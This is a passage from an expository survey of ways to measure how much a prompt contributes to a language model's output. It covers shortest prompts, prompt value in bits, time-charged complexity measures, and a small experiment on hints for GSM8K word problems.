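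Ψ_f(B) = min { Ψ_f(t) : t in B }.

For a theorem, B could contain every proof that a checker accepts, so the prompt no longer has to specify one particular wording. This is a much better way to measure ability than requiring exact reproduction. Suppose a model can prove one theorem from a 40-token statement alone, but needs a six-token hint to prove a harder theorem whose statement is also 40 tokens long. For the harder theorem, the user had to add six tokens beyond the statement.

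Behavioural prompting complexity, Ψ_f(B), measures how much a user has to say. We can't use it to judge how much the model contributed unless we also know how demanding the specification was, because adding more acceptable outputs to B can only lower Ψ_f(B) or leave it unchanged.

Cosma also defines a prompting distance, which compares two texts through their shortest prompts. Two long emails might differ in almost every sentence but have a small prompting distance because they come from notes that differ in one word.

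None of these lengths carries over from one model to another. Kolmogorov complexity carries over between programming languages, up to a constant, because an interpreter lets one language run programs written in another. The equivalent for language models would be a fixed prompt that made one model respond to every later prompt exactly as another would. No such prompt seems possible, since it would have to fit everything the second model had learned from its training data into the first model's context window. So no constant limits the difference between models. The shortest prompt for a poem may be four tokens for one model and the entire poem for another, and a third may be unable to produce the poem at all. Cosma accepts this and treats the tokenizer, the chat template and the decoding rule as parts of f along with the weights, so the lengths have to be measured again whenever any of these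 changes.

Prompting complexity is computable in principle, because a model's context window is finite and one could try every prompt that fits. In practice, there are too many to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens, and requiring them to be readable still leaves far too many. Pass notes that no method much better than this enumeration is known, and avoids the search by treating the model's sampling randomness, rather than the prompt, as the program.

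Searching is also harder with current models than it was with Pythia. Hernández-Orallo notes that gradient-guided methods can't be applied to reasoning models, because only the last part of the output matters and the thinking before it can vary. His procedure has a language model suggest shorter wordings and then checks whether they work. The result is still an upper bound, and how tight it is depends on how good the suggestions are.

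### A whole text in a single vector

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and an ordinary prompt can use only the vectors that belong to tokens in the vocabulary. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues removed this restriction in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025). They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the numbers in one input vector, for up to 5,000 steps, until the model predicted a chosen text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to predict 1,568 tokens from a book with at least 99% accuracy.

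If the vector counts as one token, this is a compression ratio of 1,568. The same model reproduced 792 tokens of words drawn at random from a dictionary, which no model could have memorised. By the rule for ACR, this meaningless list would count as far better memorised than any famous quotation. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid this result only because they require the prompt to consist of real tokens.

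The paradox disappears when we count bits. The vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that the raw text is about 0.8 times the size of the vector. A better code makes the text much smaller still, because the model can already predict most of it. On the books, the vector reduced the number of bits the model needed to encode the text by 4,866 on average, about 7% of the vector's own size.

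| Prompt | Target | Ratio in tokens | Ratio in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 arbitrary tokens (449 bits) | 100 tokens of prose (300 bits) | 3.3 | 0.67 |
| 30 tokens of readable prose (90 bits) | 100 tokens of prose (300 bits) | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| One trained vector (65,536 bits) | 1,568 tokens from a book (about 4,900 bits) | 1,568 | 0.07 |

The experiment also gives a good reason to prefer bits to tokens. The saving was 4,769 bits for fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, and 4,541 bits for the random words. In tokens, the model's limit for random words was half its limit for books, but in bits the limits were nearly the same. The part of the text that the model can't predict fills up the vector, and a vector can hold more tokens of familiar prose only because each token has less of this unpredictable part.

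The figure of 1,568 tokens comes from teacher forcing, like the successes in the ACR code, and has the same problem. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) let Llama-3.1-8B write freely from vectors made this way, and the model got only about 40% of the tokens right on average. The few errors under teacher forcing tended to fall on the first or second token, and in free generation a wrong token there derails the rest. The paper's own method lengthens the target by one token only after the model reproduces the current target perfectly. It reached 1,438 tokens on average, so most of the original claim holds.

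Tarasov and colleagues then tested whether the model could use such a vector for anything else by placing it before multiple-choice questions. They kept the original text in the context, so the model lost no information. Accuracy still fell moderately, and when the model had to write out answers instead of choosing among them, it lost almost all of its ability. The vector seems to push the model through one fixed sequence of outputs without giving it information that it can use. Exact reproduction is therefore a risky target for measuring ability, since a prompt that makes a model recite a text can also make it worse at answering questions.

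### The shortest lesson

A prompt can also convey a rule for the model to apply to new cases. Machine teaching, which studies how to choose the best examples for a learner, has a measure called teaching size that is similar to the length of the shortest prompt. The teaching size of a concept is the number of bits in the smallest set of examples from which a given learner identifies it. Researchers in this field used to count the examples instead, which has the same flaw as counting tokens, because a single example can be very long.

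*Think Big, Teach Small* (Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues, 2021) tried such minimal lessons on GPT-3. The concepts were small programs that turn one string of binary digits into another, written in a language with only seven instructions. The study assumed an ideal learner who always picks the shortest program that fits the examples, and found the smallest set of examples that would teach each concept to that learner. No set contained more than seven bits of inputs and outputs.

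One example, the input 0 with the output 0, is enough to teach the ideal learner "print the first character". The program for that rule has a single instruction, so the learner tries it first. A person would be at least as likely to guess that the rule is to copy the input, and would then answer 00000 with 00000 instead of 0.

Across 300 concepts, the largest GPT-3 model answered 18% of new cases correctly after the minimal lesson, 31% after two more examples and 43% after five more. For the simplest programs, accuracy rose from 37% to 75%, and for the most complex from 10% to 22%. In a smaller comparison with eight concepts, the same model did better than the average of 30 human volunteers. The minimal lessons mostly failed, but they were minimal for a different learner, and here too the shortest prompt depends on the reader. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues didn't search for the shortest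 lessons for GPT-3, and those might use quite different examples.

This design has a clear advantage over asking for a known text, because a model can't succeed by copying. The test inputs were not in the examples, and seven bits are far too few to hold the answers for all possible inputs. A correct answer therefore depends partly on which rules the model treats as likely. It may also depend partly on luck. When the rule is to print the first character, every correct answer is a single binary digit, so a coin flip would get half of them right.

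## How much a prompt raises the probability of an answer

We can take a prompt that somebody wrote and measure how much more likely it made the text. Unlike finding the shortest prompt that produces the text, this needs no search, and it suits people who want to know what their own prompt contributed rather than what the best possible prompt would have.

For a model that answers without thinking first, the prompt value of a prompt p for a target y is

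log₂ [ P(y | p) / P(y) ].

Here P(y | p) is the probability that the model, after reading p, writes exactly y and then stops, and P(y) is the same probability without p. In terms of code length, the prompt value is the number of bits needed to encode the target without the prompt minus the number needed with it. Suppose a model would write a certain proof with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, and a hint raises this to 2⁻²⁰. The hint's value is 180 bits, so it makes the proof 2¹⁸⁰ times as likely, or roughly 10⁵⁴ times. The model will still write that exact proof only about once in a million attempts, so a high prompt value doesn't mean that the prompt works reliably. No prompt can have a value above 200 bits for this proof, because a probability can't exceed one.

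The logarithms add up along the text, so we can see which tokens the prompt helped with. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) use the question "What is the capital of Japan?" and the answer "The capital is Tokyo" to illustrate the two probabilities. With some invented figures, the sum might look like this:

| Token of the answer | Bits without the question | Bits with the question | Bits saved |
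|---|---|---|---|
| The | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| capital | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| is | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tokyo | 7 | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| End of the answer | 1 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | 26 | 4 | 22 |

Half of the saving is on the word "capital", which the question contains. Another 6.9 bits are saved on "Tokyo", which the question doesn't contain. The fact was already in the model, and the question only selected it. Prompt value counts everything the prompt made more likely, wherever the information came from.

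Oyama and colleagues computed these savings for several hundred open models on collections of instructions with ready-made answers. For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the Tulu 3 collection, an answer from that collection took about 322 bits to encode on average without its prompt and 181 with it, so the prompt reduced the average by about 140 bits. The saving depends heavily on the model. Training the small model SmolLM2-1.7B on Tulu 3 raised the average saving for the same prompts and answers from 113 bits to 162.

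### Randomness as the program

Pass derives the formula, which compares probabilities, from Kolmogorov complexity. The language model takes the place of the universal computer, and the program is the randomness that the model uses to choose its tokens.

All these random choices can come from a single number between 0 and 1. As in arithmetic coding, each possible output has its own interval, as wide as the output's probability, and the model writes the output whose interval contains the number. A program is a string of bits that gives the number's first binary digits. The program 0101, for example, restricts the number to the interval from 0.3125 to 0.375. If that whole interval lies inside one output's interval, the program forces the model to write that output. The complexity of a text, given a prompt, is the length of the shortest program that forces it.

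This length is at least −log₂ P and less than −log₂ P + 2 bits, where P is the probability of the text. The lower bound holds because a program of m binary digits restricts the number to a range of width 2⁻ᵐ, which fits inside a stretch of width P only if m is at least −log₂ P.

The upper bound follows from dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal cells of width s, where s is the largest power of one half that is no greater than q/2, and is therefore more than q/4. The first cell boundary at or after the left end of the text's stretch is less than s from that end, so the cell that begins there ends less than 2s from it. Since 2s is at most q, the cell fits inside the stretch. Specifying the cell takes −log₂ s digits, which is less than −log₂ q + 2.

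For example, if the stretch runs from 0.30 to 0.45, then q is 0.15 and −log₂ q is about 2.7. The cells are 1/16 wide, and the first one that fits inside the stretch runs from 0.3125 to 0.375, so the four-digit program 0101 forces the text.

Prompt value is the difference between two such lengths, one without the prompt and one with it. Each length exceeds its −log₂ P by less than 2 bits, so their difference is within 2 bits of the difference in −log₂ P. In the earlier example, the 180-bit hint makes the shortest program between 178 and 182 bits shorter.

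Pass recommends using the probabilities in practice because they tolerate small errors, whereas finding the exact program requires the model's full distribution at every step. For a 600-token proof, an evaluator adds up 1,202 logarithms, one for each token and one for the end of the text under each of the two conditions. If each logarithm is accurate to a thousandth of a bit, the total is accurate to about 1.2 bits.

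Cosma's prompting complexity treats the prompt as the program, whereas Pass treats the model and its prompt together as the machine. In Pass's approach, every text the model could write has a program, even if no prompt makes the model produce it under greedy decoding, as may be the case for some texts. This approach also separates a prompt's length from its effect.

### A percentage instead of bits

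A value of 180 bits is hard to interpret without knowing how many bits the target cost in the first place. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, divide one by the other:

human contribution = [ −log₂ P(y) + log₂ P(y | p) ] / [ −log₂ P(y) ].

In the example, this is 180/200, or 0.9. A useless prompt gets 0, and a prompt that makes the model certain to write the text gets 1.

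The percentage is hard to check against human judgement, because nobody can tell by reading a text whether a person supplied 60% or 80% of it. People may agree more easily about which of two texts came more from its prompt.

Users of a closed model often can't see its probabilities, so they would need a surrogate, a second model that calculates the score for the first one's text. A surrogate may well rank contributions in the same order as the original model. But a surrogate's score of 180 bits no longer means that the prompt made the original model 2¹⁸⁰ times as likely to write the text.

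Text length should affect the percentage less than the raw prompt value. If a text becomes twice as long and its negative log probabilities with and without the prompt both double, the prompt value doubles but the percentage stays the same. Temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens, changes both probabilities, but not necessarily in proportion. Anyone comparing two scores should therefore calculate them at the same temperature.

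A percentage is also easy to misread as a share of the text. Suppose a model has memorized "Ozymandias" and would produce it with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ without a prompt. If someone types the title, the probability rises to one half. The title supplies 39 of the 40 bits, for a score of 0.975, even though all fourteen lines came from the model's memory. The score is high because the 40 bits measure only the selection of this poem from everything the model might have written, and the person made most of that selection. The denominator excludes the information already stored in the model, so the more a model has stored, the easier it is for a short request to get a high percentage.

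The underlying formula is called pointwise mutual information, which Pass traces to a 1961 book by Robert Fano and to work by Church and Hanks in 1990 on words that tend to occur together. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) used its average over many cases, the mutual information, to choose prompts. They wrote 20 prompt templates for each of eight datasets. For each template, they measured how varied the model's answers were across 500 questions and subtracted how unsure the model was about each single question. A template scores highest when it leads to confident answers that differ from question to question. With the largest GPT-3 model, choosing the highest-scoring template closed 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best one's, and it picked the most accurate template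 for three of the eight datasets.

Sorensen and colleagues' method was attractive because it needed no correct answers, but this also means that mutual information can't detect a consistent mistake. A template that made the model answer "yes" whenever it should answer "no", and the reverse, would score as high as a perfect one. The method worked less well with smaller models, and on some datasets the templates with higher mutual information were less accurate for those models.

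### Short prompts worth hundreds of bits

A single token can have a very high prompt value. Suppose a developer trains a model to recite a 500-bit passage whenever it sees a certain rare word. The word takes 16.6 bits at the flat rate, but it may save nearly all of the passage's 500 bits. Pass compares this to a short key that decrypts a long message.

The trigger word contains none of the passage, so the passage must have been in the model. Suppose instead that a system prompt contains an encrypted message of 10,000 bits, the user types a 128-bit key, and the model can decrypt the message. The key raises the log probability of the message by almost 10,000 bits, but the message was already in the system prompt, and the model contributed only the decryption.

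If a short prompt greatly raises the probability of an answer, most of the answer was already in the model or in something else it could read. With a long prompt, we can't tell from the increase alone where most of the answer came from, because the prompt may contain the whole answer or only one line that mattered among pages that had no effect.

Keys also make it hard to divide credit between two people. The value of two messages together is the value of the first plus the value of the second given the first. If one person supplies the encrypted text and another then supplies the key, the encrypted text gets about zero and the key gets 10,000 bits. If the key comes first, it gets about zero and the encrypted text gets the 10,000 bits. Pass suggests valuing a conversation message by message in this way, which gives a consistent total but makes the split depend on who spoke last.

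The effects of ordinary additions to a prompt may simply add up. Oyama and colleagues tested 552 models by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts, repeating each prompt, and doing both. The effect of both changes on the average log probability of the answers was close to the sum of the separate effects, with a correlation of 0.987 across models. The test covered only two mild changes, so we can't infer from it how often two real hints depend on each other the way a key and an encrypted message do.

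### Prompts with negative value

A misleading prompt can make the right answer less likely. If the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/64, the prompt is worth −5 bits. Unlike a program on Kolmogorov's universal computer, a language model can't be relied on to ignore an unhelpful input. If the prompt asks for French and the target is a long English text, the prompt's value can be hundreds of bits below zero.

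A correct hint can lower the probability of the right answer. Pass gave a small reasoning model the first step of the reference solution to each of twelve grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The step clearly helped on six of the problems when the model could think before answering. But when the model had to answer at once, the same step made the right number less likely on five of those six.

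One of the twelve problems, about birds at a lake, suggests how this might happen. The answer is 1,300, but the first step ends with "600 birds on the second day". A model that has to give a number right after reading this might well give 600. This explanation is a guess, but it's a reason not to treat a negative value as proof that a hint was wrong.

A related measure can also be negative in a single case, though not on average. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, a 2021 paper, measures the benefit of the inputs by comparing a model trained to predict labels from them with one trained to predict labels without them. When the benefit is negative, guessing the most common label would have been better. One possible reason is that the case is mislabeled.

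Prompt value is also non-negative on average if the target is whatever the model writes after reading the prompt. The prompt that is worth −5 bits for the right answer may raise the probability of a wrong answer from 1/64 to 1/2, which makes it worth 5 bits for that wrong answer. Someone who types nonsense and receives nonsense back will usually get credit too. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out who influenced a text, but to find out who helped solve a problem, the evaluator has to use the right answer as the target, whatever the model produced.

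### Padding and the choice of target

Pass describes a simple way to inflate a prompt's measured contribution. Suppose a model can prove a conjecture without help, and the proof takes 500 bits to encode. A person makes up a string of 50 random tokens and declares that the target is the proof followed by this string, which adds about 830 bits. The person then puts the string in the prompt and asks the model to append it to the proof. The prompt saves about 830 bits but contributes nothing to the mathematics. Dividing by the total doesn't fix this, since the person's share is still 830/1,330, or 62%.

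The calculation is correct for the target the person declared, but that target was a poor choice. Pass discusses three ways to choose a better one.

If the answer has a canonical form, the evaluator can use that instead of the model's exact text. For a word problem, this is the final number, which has no room for a random string. But proofs and essays have no agreed canonical form, and a standard version of a poem would remove much of what its author cared about. A short canonical answer also limits how much any prompt can raise the answer's probability. If a model would guess a three-digit number with a probability of about one in a thousand, even the best hint can raise the number's log probability by only about 10 bits.

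We can measure how much a prompt raises the probability that a checker accepts the proof, rather than the probability of the proof's exact text, so that padding has no effect. Pass defines this measure for models that think before answering, but for a model that answers at once it amounts to comparing success rates. If the model produces an acceptable proof once in 1,000 attempts without a hint and in half of its attempts with one, the hint contributes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

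This target is probably the most useful of the three when a reliable checker exists, because it counts all acceptable proofs together. However, the evaluator can no longer add up the probabilities along a single known text and has to run the model many times, perhaps millions if it rarely succeeds without the hint. A better or simpler proof also counts no more than any other acceptable proof. Pasting in the whole proof raises the success rate to about one, a gain of 10 bits, which is hardly more than the 9 bits from a good hint. We therefore still need the lengths of these prompts to tell them apart.

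Where there is no checker, Pass suggests having another model paraphrase the text and then measuring the prompt's value for the paraphrase. The random string should disappear, while a real idea should survive. Pass leaves testing this to future work, and it may not always succeed because the model has to separate meaning from wording. It might keep a random string disguised as variable names, or remove an unusual step that was the main idea.

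Measuring the probability of one exact wording causes problems even when nobody is cheating. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that different ways of giving the same answer compete for probability. A model asked which country in North America has the most people may divide its probability among "USA", "United States" and "United States of America". If a prompt shifts the model from "USA" to "United States", it has negative value for the target "USA", although the answer is the same. A 600-token proof has far more equivalent wordings, and a prompt can gain or lose many bits just by changing the notation.

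### What counts as no prompt

P(y) is the probability of the target without the prompt. For any particular proof, this probability is tiny, because an empty prompt doesn't specify which theorem to prove. Stating the question is therefore enough to raise the proof's log probability by many bits.

Suppose the proof takes 1,200 bits to encode if the model has read nothing, 500 once it has read the question, and 200 once it has also read a hint. Compared with an empty prompt, the question and the hint together reduce the length by 1,000 bits, 700 of which come from the question. Compared with the question alone, the hint reduces it by 300. The human contribution score is 0.83 with the empty prompt as the baseline and 0.6 with the question as the baseline.

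The right baseline depends on whose contribution we are measuring. In an examination, the examiner supplies the question, so the question belongs in the baseline and only the added help counts. The same goes for somebody who types in one of Erdős's problems, since they didn't pose it. But if a researcher spent years arriving at a good question, its 700 bits should count too. Pass allows either choice by treating any fixed background text as part of the model. In the GSM8K experiment, the question is part of the baseline, since it is present both with and without the hint.

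An empty prompt can also give unreliable estimates of P(y). Holtzman and colleagues found that these estimates "vary wildly" because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not learned to produce isolated answers without a prompt. They replaced the empty prompt with a few words that fit the type of task. To judge "it was 3 AM" as a reason for a bar closing, for example, they compared its probability after "The bar closed because" with its probability after "because" alone. This baseline often made the measure more informative, but not for every task. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, choosing the option with the highest ratio between the two probabilities, rather than the most probable option, raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the right continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%.

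The input to a chat model includes markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. Oyama and colleagues keep these markers and leave the space for the message empty. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that, for code lengths in general, the tokenizer, separators and formatting rules are all part of what the model conditions on. If these differ between the two conditions, some of the measured value may come from the formatting.

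*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) measures how one word of a prompt affects the probability of an answer. It averages the answer's probability over all the tokens that could take the word's place, giving more weight to those that fit the surrounding text. Deleting the word could leave an ungrammatical sentence, and the model might respond to the bad grammar instead. The word's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability with the actual word to the weighted average.

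The same approach works for whole prompts. We can compare the answer's probability given the prompt with its average probability over prompts drawn at random from those people might send. Oyama and colleagues point out that the ratio is true pointwise mutual information only when it uses this kind of average, and that their empty prompt is a practical substitute. They compared the two methods for 26 models, using ten random reassignments of prompts to answers, and found that the results were positively correlated. This supports using the empty prompt to compare models, but not to measure how much a single prompt contributes.

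The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured value of a single prompt. If people send the prompt p with probability w, the average probability of the target y across prompts is at least w × P(y | p), because the average includes p. Measured against this average, the value of p is therefore at most −log₂ w bits, the code length of the prompt itself. A trigger word drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a value of at most 16.6 bits, even if it makes the model produce a passage that would otherwise take 500 bits to encode.

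Averaging over prompts restores the limit from Kolmogorov's theory, where a prompt never saves more bits than it takes to describe. The limit holds only if the average includes p. An average estimated from ten other prompts would almost certainly leave out the trigger, and so would still credit it with hundreds of bits. The full average credits the trigger only for being the right word out of 100,000, while a comparison with the empty prompt also credits it for the passage that the model had stored.

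## Charging for computation as well as bits

A hint can save work even if the solver would eventually have found the answer alone. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure this kind of help, because it puts no limit on how long a program may run.

A short program can prove any provable theorem by checking every string, shortest first, until it finds a proof. A hint therefore barely reduces the proof's Kolmogorov complexity, even if it saves a great deal of computation. Suppose the first proof the program finds is 100 bits long and a computer can check a billion strings per second. Trying 2¹⁰⁰ strings would take about 40 trillion years. If a hint supplies the first 60 bits, only 2⁴⁰ strings remain, and checking them takes 18 minutes.

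Another proof of the same theorem, much further down the list, can have high complexity, and a hint can then save many bits. But those bits only distinguish that proof from other valid ones, which doesn't help someone who just wants the theorem proved.

Achille and Soatto (2025) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that the same reasoning makes training look worthless. A solver with a proof checker can find every proof without studying any mathematics, so by Shannon's or Kolmogorov's measure its training data give it no information about the task, even though they help it find proofs faster.

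A hint can be useful solely because it saves computation. A table of the second million digits of π has almost no Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can compute the digits, but it spares its reader the work of computing them. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett proposed measuring such work separately, as logical depth. If a computer runs random programs, an object is deep when nearly all the runs that produce it take a long time. A random string is not deep, because a program can contain the string and print it immediately, and neither is a long row of zeros. But depth and complexity are separate numbers, so to value a hint we still have to weigh the bits it saves against the time it saves.

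### Bits and time on one scale

The simplest way to rule out very long searches is to set a time limit, T, and count only programs that print the target within T steps. If the limit is 2⁴⁰ steps and each candidate takes one step, the exhaustive program can't find the 100-bit proof in time. A program needs about 60 bits of the proof built in so that it can search for the other 40. The 60-bit hint is now worth about 60 bits, as it should be. But the limit is arbitrary, and the measure ignores any time saved below it. A hint that supplied 80 bits of the proof would shorten the remaining search from 2⁴⁰ strings to 2²⁰ but score no higher than the 60-bit hint, because both searches finish within the limit.

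Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, has no fixed limit and charges for time instead:

Kt(y | p) = the minimum, over all programs that print y given p, of program length + log₂(running time).

The logarithm puts time on the same scale as bits, because each missing bit doubles the number of candidates to try. For the 100-bit proof, the running time of a program with nothing built in counts as about 100 bits. If 20 bits of the proof are built in, the program's length counts as 20 bits and its running time as 80, for the same total. In general, a 20-bit hint helps as much as being able to search 2²⁰ times longer, or about a million times. If the program with the hint takes one second, the program without it takes 12 days.

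Prime numbers are a less artificial example. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that the fastest known method for producing a prime of n binary digits without random choices takes about 2^(n/2) steps. A short program can use this method, so for n = 1,000 there is a prime with a Kt of not much more than 500 bits. Writing that prime out would take 1,000 bits, while its plain Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Conversely, if some 1,000-bit prime had a Kt of only 100 bits, a search through short programs could find a prime of that size in roughly 2^100 steps.

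Counting time as well as bits also solves the problem with exhaustive proof search. Krajíček (2021), in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, defines the difficulty of a statement as the lowest Kt of any of its proofs, given the statement. If this is i bits, any search program of length a needs at least about 2^(i−a) steps to find a proof, and some search program needs at most 2^(ci) steps, where c is a constant. So a statement whose proofs all have high Kt is hard to prove by search. The two limits can be far apart, though. If c were 2 and i were 100, they would be about 2^(100−a) and 2²⁰⁰ steps, so Kt can't give the exact speed-up from a particular hint.

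Krajíček also shows that a short proof can be very hard to find. The example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The statement to be proved is that any input producing a given output has a certain hidden property. A short proof consists of the input, an argument that no other input produces the same output, and a check of the property. But anyone who could find such proofs efficiently could also work out the hidden property from the output, which is infeasible if the function is one-way. Being given the input as a hint would eliminate nearly all of the search, even though the proof is short.

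Kt is computable in principle, unlike plain Kolmogorov complexity, but no efficient method for computing it is known. As Lu and Oliveira report, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that complexity with a fixed time limit is hard to estimate for random strings if and only if one-way functions exist. Modern cryptography depends on such functions, so if it is secure, no fast general method can estimate this complexity.

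### Prompt value for a model that thinks first

As with plain code length, we can make the measure practical by replacing the universal computer with the language model. But a reasoning model writes thinking tokens before its final output, so comparing the probability of the target with and without the prompt is not enough. That probability is now an average over everything the model might think, and a few very improbable lines of thought that happen to reach the target can dominate it. Also, a model that can solve the problem given enough time may have a probability close to one of producing the target, with or without a hint in the prompt. The ratio of the two probabilities would then not reflect the hint's effect, even if the hint reduced an hour of thinking to a minute.

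Pass deals with both problems by adapting Kt. The evaluator has the model write a line of thought, h, after reading the prompt p. For every possible stopping point t, the evaluator keeps only the first t tokens of h, adds the marker that ends the thinking, and calculates the probability that the model would now write the target y. The complexity of the target for this line of thought is

min over t of { −log₂ P(y | p, first t tokens of h) + log₂ cost(t) },

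where cost(t) is the amount of computation, expressed in tokens. The evaluator repeats this for many lines of thought and takes the median. The prompt value is the median without the prompt minus the median with it.

Invented figures for one typical line of thought in each condition illustrate how this works. Each thinking token counts as one unit of computation, and everything else counts as 32 units in total.

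| Thinking tokens kept | log₂ of cost | Bits for the answer, no hint | Total, no hint | Bits for the answer, with hint | Total, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| 224 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 1 | 9 |
| 992 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 10 |
| 4,064 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| 16,352 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

This hint would be worth −2 bits if the model had to answer immediately, and nothing if it always thought for 16,352 tokens. Without the hint, the total for bits and computation is lowest, at 13 bits, when the model stops after 4,064 tokens. The hint lowers that minimum to 9 bits, reached after 224 tokens, so it is worth 4 bits.

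The model can always answer immediately, without thinking, and this limits how much a hint can be worth. In the table, the model has a 2⁻¹⁰ probability of giving the answer this way, so no hint for this question can be worth more than 10 bits. For a yes-or-no question that the model would guess correctly half the time, the limit is one bit, even if working out the answer takes a million tokens.

When a checker is available, a version of Pass avoids this. It uses the checker's verdict as the target and requires the model to write the whole proof in its thinking, so a lucky guess at a short answer no longer helps. It measures how much computation each line of thought uses before the checker first accepts. The prompt value is the base-2 logarithm of the median without the hint divided by the median with it. If the model needs a median of 64,000 tokens without a hint and 1,000 with it, the prompt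 value is 6 bits.

### What a bit is worth in tokens

Prompt value in this sense can also be understood in terms of the number of tokens needed to produce the target. Suppose we cut a line of thought at some point and have the model repeatedly write an answer from there until it produces the target. If each attempt succeeds with probability g, the model needs 1/g attempts on average. If each attempt uses c tokens, the expected total is c/g tokens, and log₂(c/g) = −log₂ g + log₂ c, which is the sum in the formula.

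In the table, the model without the hint needs two attempts on average at 4,096 tokens each, or 8,192 tokens. With the hint, it needs two attempts at 256 tokens each, or 512 tokens. The ratio is 16, or 2⁴. A prompt value of b bits therefore means that producing the target typically takes 2ᵇ times as many tokens without the prompt as with it.

This counts the bits and computation needed to reproduce an answer that somebody already has, and discovering that answer could take far more. The evaluator finds the best stopping point by looking up the probability of the known answer, which a person still searching couldn't do. The calculation also leaves out the work of finding the hint.

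Pass uses the median rather than the mean partly because one line of thought in a billion may find the decisive idea by luck, and that shouldn't determine the value assigned to a hint. The logarithm of the median number of tokens required also equals the median of the logarithms, so a hint's value in bits converts exactly into a ratio of typical token requirements. Means don't have this property. If three lines of thought require 2¹⁰, 2¹² and 2²⁰ tokens, the median is 12 bits either way, but the mean of the logarithms is 14 while the logarithm of the mean is about 18.4. Other quantiles would also work. For example, the 20th percentile describes how much a hint helps on the model's better attempts.

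The median is also fairly easy to estimate. Pass proves that, with k lines of thought in each condition, both sample medians lie between the 0.5 − ζ and 0.5 + ζ quantiles of their true distributions with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−2kζ²). With 64 lines and ζ = 0.2, both medians fall between the true 30th and 70th percentiles with probability at least 97.6%. Narrowing the range to the 45th to 55th percentiles with 95% confidence takes about 880 lines per condition.

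However, the guarantee limits the estimate's error in percentiles, not in bits. If the model's 30th and 70th percentiles are six bits apart, the estimate could be off by several bits.

Long targets can also require a lot of computation, because the evaluator needs the probability of the whole target at every stopping point. For a 600-token proof and 10,000 tokens of thinking, the evaluator must process about six million tokens for each line of thought. A short number takes much less computation to score, so it is convenient for a first test.

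### Twelve word problems

Pass tested this measure on twelve GSM8K problems and found that a correct first step often lowered the probability of the right answer. The test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Pass sampled 100 problems at random and kept the first twelve whose reference solutions had at least three steps. For each problem, the model wrote 64 chains of thought with the first reference step as a prompt and 64 without it.

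Pass put the step inside the model's own thinking, as though the model had written it. In a preliminary comparison, the same step had much less effect in the user's message, perhaps because the model treated it as a claim to check.

Pass calculated the value at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. The value was positive at all three in the six problems where the step clearly helped. In five of those problems, the step had made an immediate right answer less likely, so a measure that ignored thinking would have counted it as harmful. When the model could think, it reached a high probability of the right answer in fewer tokens with the step than without it.

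In the other six problems, the effect ranged from harmful to negligible or mixed. For some problems the value changed sign between percentiles, so the same step could help on the model's better attempts and hurt on its worse ones, or the reverse. The reference steps were correct but written for people, and a correct step can be redundant for a model or send it in an unhelpful direction.

The results also depend on how much computation each token counts for. A model reads many tokens in parallel but writes them one at a time, so by default Pass gives writing a token 32 times the weight of reading one. One convention counts the thinking at full weight in every attempt, as if it were written again each time, while the other assumes the thinking already exists and each attempt only reads it.

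Suppose a 30-token hint shortens the thinking from 500 tokens to 100 without changing the final probability of the answer. If the question is 150 tokens long and the answer is six, the hint is worth 2.2 bits under the first convention and 0.8 under the second.

For several of the six problems with consistently positive values, the value under the second convention was close to zero, so the hint probably only saved the model from writing steps it would have written anyway. In other cases much of the value remained, which suggests that the hint also steered the model toward the right answer. The two conventions suit different situations. Someone who generates new thinking for every attempt uses the computation needed to write it each time, while someone who reuses a good line of thought many times mostly uses the computation needed to read it.

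Pass presents the experiment as an illustration, and it can't support more than that. The problems are easy and come from GSM8K's public training set, which the model may have seen. Pass selected the six problems because their values were positive, so those values are not evidence that first steps usually help. The informative result is the reversal in five of the six. The test also had no control in which the model received an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

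Sixty-four lines of thought are also too few to estimate the outer percentiles precisely. The guarantee is only that, with a probability of about 96%, the measured 20th percentile lies somewhere between the true 1st and 39th. The actual error is probably smaller, since the guarantee is conservative, but only a much larger test could show how often hints help some attempts and hurt others.

### The cost of searching with restarts

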